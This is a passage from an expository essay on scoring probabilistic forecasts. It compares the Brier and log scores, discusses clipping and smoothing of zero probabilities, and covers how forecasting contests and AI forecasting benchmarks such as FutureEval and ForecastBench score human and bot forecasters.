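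Jewson (2018) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. He considers a user who needs a general measure because they do not yet know what decisions a forecast will support. In his example, an event has a probability of 1/10, one forecaster always says 0, and another always says 1/4. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who rules the event out scores better. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it gives no chance to an event that happens one time in ten. He recommends the likelihood instead, which becomes zero for this forecaster as soon as the event occurs.

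The forecast of 0 leads users with thresholds below 0.1 to the wrong decision, and the forecast of 1/4 does the same for users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25. If thresholds are spread evenly, the second group is larger and loses more in total, so the Brier score's ranking is correct for that population. Jewson's intuition fits people who can take cheap precautions against serious losses, such as the council that can spend £1,000 to avoid a loss of £1 million. If the first forecaster said 0.01 instead of 0, the log score would still favor 1/4 and the Brier score would still favor the first forecaster.

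Jewson says that the likelihood favours 1/4 in every sample, but it favours 0 when the event never occurs. In ten cases, that has a probability of 35%, and the likelihood is then 1 for the forecast of 0 and 0.056 for the forecast of 1/4. On a small test set, an overconfident forecaster can therefore have the best log score until an event that it gave a near-zero probability occurs.

### Clipping and smoothing

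Many zeros come from the methods that produce the probabilities. Isotonic regression, a common way to calibrate a classifier, replaces each raw score with the frequency of the event among calibration cases with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If the event never occurred among the cases with the lowest scores, they get a probability of zero. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) shows that under realistic assumptions a classifier calibrated this way is almost certain to have an infinite log loss once the test set is large enough. Platt's method, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve and includes a correction against extreme values, never gives an infinite log loss. A classifier that predicts each item in a sequence from past frequencies also gives zero to any item it hasn't seen. *Tracking Changing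 Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) limits the loss on such items by reserving a small probability for them.

People who score classifiers deal with zeros in several ways. George and colleagues raised low assigned probabilities to a floor of 0.005 and left the rest alone. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) calls this kind of loss the cut-off log loss. It is not proper, because a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting her belief. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and she believes that an event has a probability of 0.02. If she reports 0.02, her expected log score is −0.098. If she reports 0, she scores 0 when the event doesn't happen and ln 0.01 when it does, so her expected score rises to −0.092. With two outcomes and a small floor, reporting 0 gives a better expected score than reporting the true belief whenever that belief is below about *e* (2.7) times the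 floor. Even without deliberate misreporting, a floor of this kind makes overconfident networks look better than they are.

Nelson's limit applies at both ends, so a forecast of complete certainty receives a penalty even when it turns out right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that with two outcomes honest reports stay optimal inside the limits, and that for a belief outside them the best permitted report is the nearer limit. In the threshold account, the clipped log loss is, apart from a constant, the loss from mistakes for users whose thresholds lie between the two limits, with the log score's usual weights. A scorer can therefore set the limit at the smallest probability on which anyone would act. However, the score no longer distinguishes forecasts at or beyond the limit, so with a limit of 0.01, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.0001 tie.

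Smoothing changes the forecast instead of the score, by mixing the classifier's probabilities with a small share of equal probabilities for all the classes. With two classes and a share of 1%, a forecast of 1 becomes 0.995 and a forecast of 0 becomes 0.005. The probabilities still sum to 1 and the ordinary log score still applies. Smoothing prevents one wrong forecast made with certainty from reducing the geometric mean to zero, but it lowers the geometric mean by about half a per cent if the certain forecasts are always right.

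*Probabilistic supervised learning* also describes a loss in which the scorer, rather than the forecaster, adds the constant, $-\log(\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p)$, where $p$ is the assigned probability. A forecaster who knows this should adjust the reported probabilities to offset it. With two outcomes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, someone who believes an outcome has probability 0.02 gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.01.

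The size of the floor can decide which classifier scores higher. Suppose classifier E assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 in 99 of 100 cases and 0 in the other, while classifier F assigns it 0.8 every time.

| Floor | Geometric mean score of E | Geometric mean score of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.860 | 0.800 |
| 0.001 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.785 | 0.800 |
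| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.638 | 0.800 |
| None | 0 | 0.800 |

The ranking changes at a floor of about seven in a million. Someone who sets the floor after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner, which supports Nelson's advice to fix the floor in advance. The Brier score needs no floor and puts E ahead, at 0.020 against 0.040.

### How often the two scores disagree

For a single case with two possible outcomes, the log and Brier scores always rank forecasts the same way, because both improve as the probability assigned to the actual outcome rises. They can disagree when there are more than two classes or when scores are averaged over many cases.

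Evidence from people suggests that the two scores seldom disagree by much. Bickel analysed five years of mid-term exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. Ranking the students by total quadratic score instead of total log score gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991. On single questions the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size.

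These students knew that their grades depended on the log score, so they had good reason to avoid probabilities near zero, where the scores differ most. Bickel discusses two experiments by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, published in 1970, that were based on the quadratic score. The rank correlations between the two scores were lower, 0.864 for 72 people forecasting share prices and 0.876 for 30 people forecasting the weather. In the weather experiment, one person rose 11 places out of 30 under the quadratic score and another fell nine. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the scoring rule may not be the only cause of the lower correlations.

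The log score and the Brier score can disagree much more when classifiers output exact zeros. In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) compares methods that condense a large collection of decision trees into a short list of rules, each with its own class probabilities. Many of these rules are based on only a few training cases, and if all of those cases belong to one class, the raw frequency is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. In an earlier method, RuleCOSI+, over 70% of the rules had a probability of exactly 1. Obregon's method, also called RCProb, smooths the probabilities. The table gives averages over 23 datasets for rules taken from random forests. The Brier score includes every class, and a higher macro-F1 means better classification.

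| Method | Log loss | Brier score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 0.443 | 0.210 | 0.828 |
| DefragTrees | 0.656 | 0.351 | 0.545 |
| inTrees | 0.721 | 0.252 | 0.778 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 1.900 | 0.228 | 0.834 |

RCProb is best on both scores, but the two scores rank the other three methods in opposite orders. The same reversal appears for rules taken from gradient boosting, another way of building tree collections. RuleCOSI+ classifies best and has the second-best Brier score, but its log loss is by far the worst because some of its predictions were certain and wrong.

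The size of the gap depends on the floor. Obregon clips probabilities at 10<sup>−15</sup>, so a zero on a true class gives a loss of 34.5 natural units. Such zeros in only about one case in 18 are enough to raise RuleCOSI+'s log loss to 1.9, whatever its other forecasts are. With a floor of 0.01, each zero would give a loss of 4.6. The log loss reveals a real defect in RuleCOSI+, but the figure of 1.9 reflects the floor as much as the method. Obregon also reports the Brier score, partly because it doesn't depend on clipping.

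### Scores in forecasting contests and benchmarks

Contests between forecasters are divided between the two scores. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, bases its scores on the logarithm. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 0% for the outcome that occurs has a log score of minus infinity. Users found it unintuitive that a log score is never positive, so the site reports rescaled versions. For yes-or-no questions, the Baseline score is

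$$100 \times \frac{\ln p - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}$$

where $p$ is the assigned probability. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct certainty scores 100, so a point is a hundredth of a bit. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to the outcome that occurred gets 49 points, one who gave 0.01 gets −564, and one who gave 0.0001 gets −1,229. The Peer score compares forecasters with one another. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's natural-log score and those of the others, so a point is a hundredth of a natural unit.

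Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. If these head-to-head points follow the Peer formula, the professionals' geometric mean score was 22% higher than the bots' in 2025 and about 0.3% higher in the latest results.

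One unexpected outcome can outweigh a gap of that size. If the bots give 0.01 to an outcome that occurs and the professionals give it 0.1, the professionals outscore the bots by 230 points on that question. In a set of 100 questions, that would move the average by 2.3 points, about nine times the gap between the teams.

Competitors protect themselves against such losses. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page notes that most winning bots cap their predictions at a minimum and a maximum. If a bot raises every forecast of 0.001 to 0.01, it loses 0.9 points each time the event doesn't happen and gains 230 when it does, so the cap raises its average score if these events happen more than about 0.4% of the time. For a bot that is somewhat overconfident about rare events, the cap improves both its calibration and its log score.

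Other forecasting projects use the Brier score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open compares its users' Brier scores with those of the community (Young, *Scoring Rules*). *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, also uses the Brier score and notes that the log score would have required adjusting forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, which were not uncommon in its data.

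ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with skilled human forecasters. Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points* put the best model about 0.017 behind the top humans on its scale. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that the two were no longer statistically distinguishable on the benchmark. ForecastBench and FutureEval use different scores and questions, but the gap is now small on both, which is some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of score.

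The choice can still affect which improvements a benchmark rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies has an average Brier score of 0.149. Learning to predict the 5% questions perfectly, with no change on the others, improves the average to 0.125. Improving the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, with no change on the others, improves the average to 0.099. The Brier score thus rewards the second improvement about twice as much, although the first solves half the questions completely.

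Under the log score the two improvements are nearly equal. Perfect knowledge of the rare events lowers the average log loss from 0.446 to 0.347. The second forecaster's better forecasts of the even-odds events lower it to 0.338, if those forecasts are well calibrated and about 0.82 and 0.18. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and a measure of calibration.
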